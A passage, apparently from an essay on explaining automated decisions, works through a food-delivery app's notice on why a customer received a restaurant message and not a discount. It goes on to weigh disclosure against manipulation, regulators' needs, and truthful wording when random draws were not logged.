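> Our system was choosing between a discount and a message about a new restaurant. Your account shows that you haven't ordered for a while and that you use coupons. Both made a discount more likely, and about seven in ten customers with the same record get one. We leave part of the choice to chance so that we can learn which messages work, and this time the random choice was the message about the new restaurant. You can tell us if anything here is wrong, and you can turn off these messages in your settings.

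This answers her question about why she didn't get a discount. She can check both facts, and she learns that neither counted against her. The sentence about learning gives the justification Górski asks for, in a form that suits such a small decision. The random draws of 5.4 and 6.0 can go in a second layer for anyone who wants them.

The reply's one drawback for the app is that it teaches customers they can improve their odds of a discount by not ordering for a while. If many did, the app could replace the third sentence with "Neither of these made a discount less likely", which is also true. A bank would have less freedom to withhold information, because the Dutch draft would require it to show a concrete risk of manipulation, explain as much as it still could and tell the applicant that it had left something out.

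A regulator would need the full log behind the reply, the message rates for other lapsed coupon users, and the documents that show why the app uses orders as its reward.

If the app had not saved its random draws, its operator could not truthfully tell the customer that chance picked her message. The operator could still tell her that the system sends the new-restaurant message to about three in ten customers with the same record as hers, and that there is no log of what decided her message.
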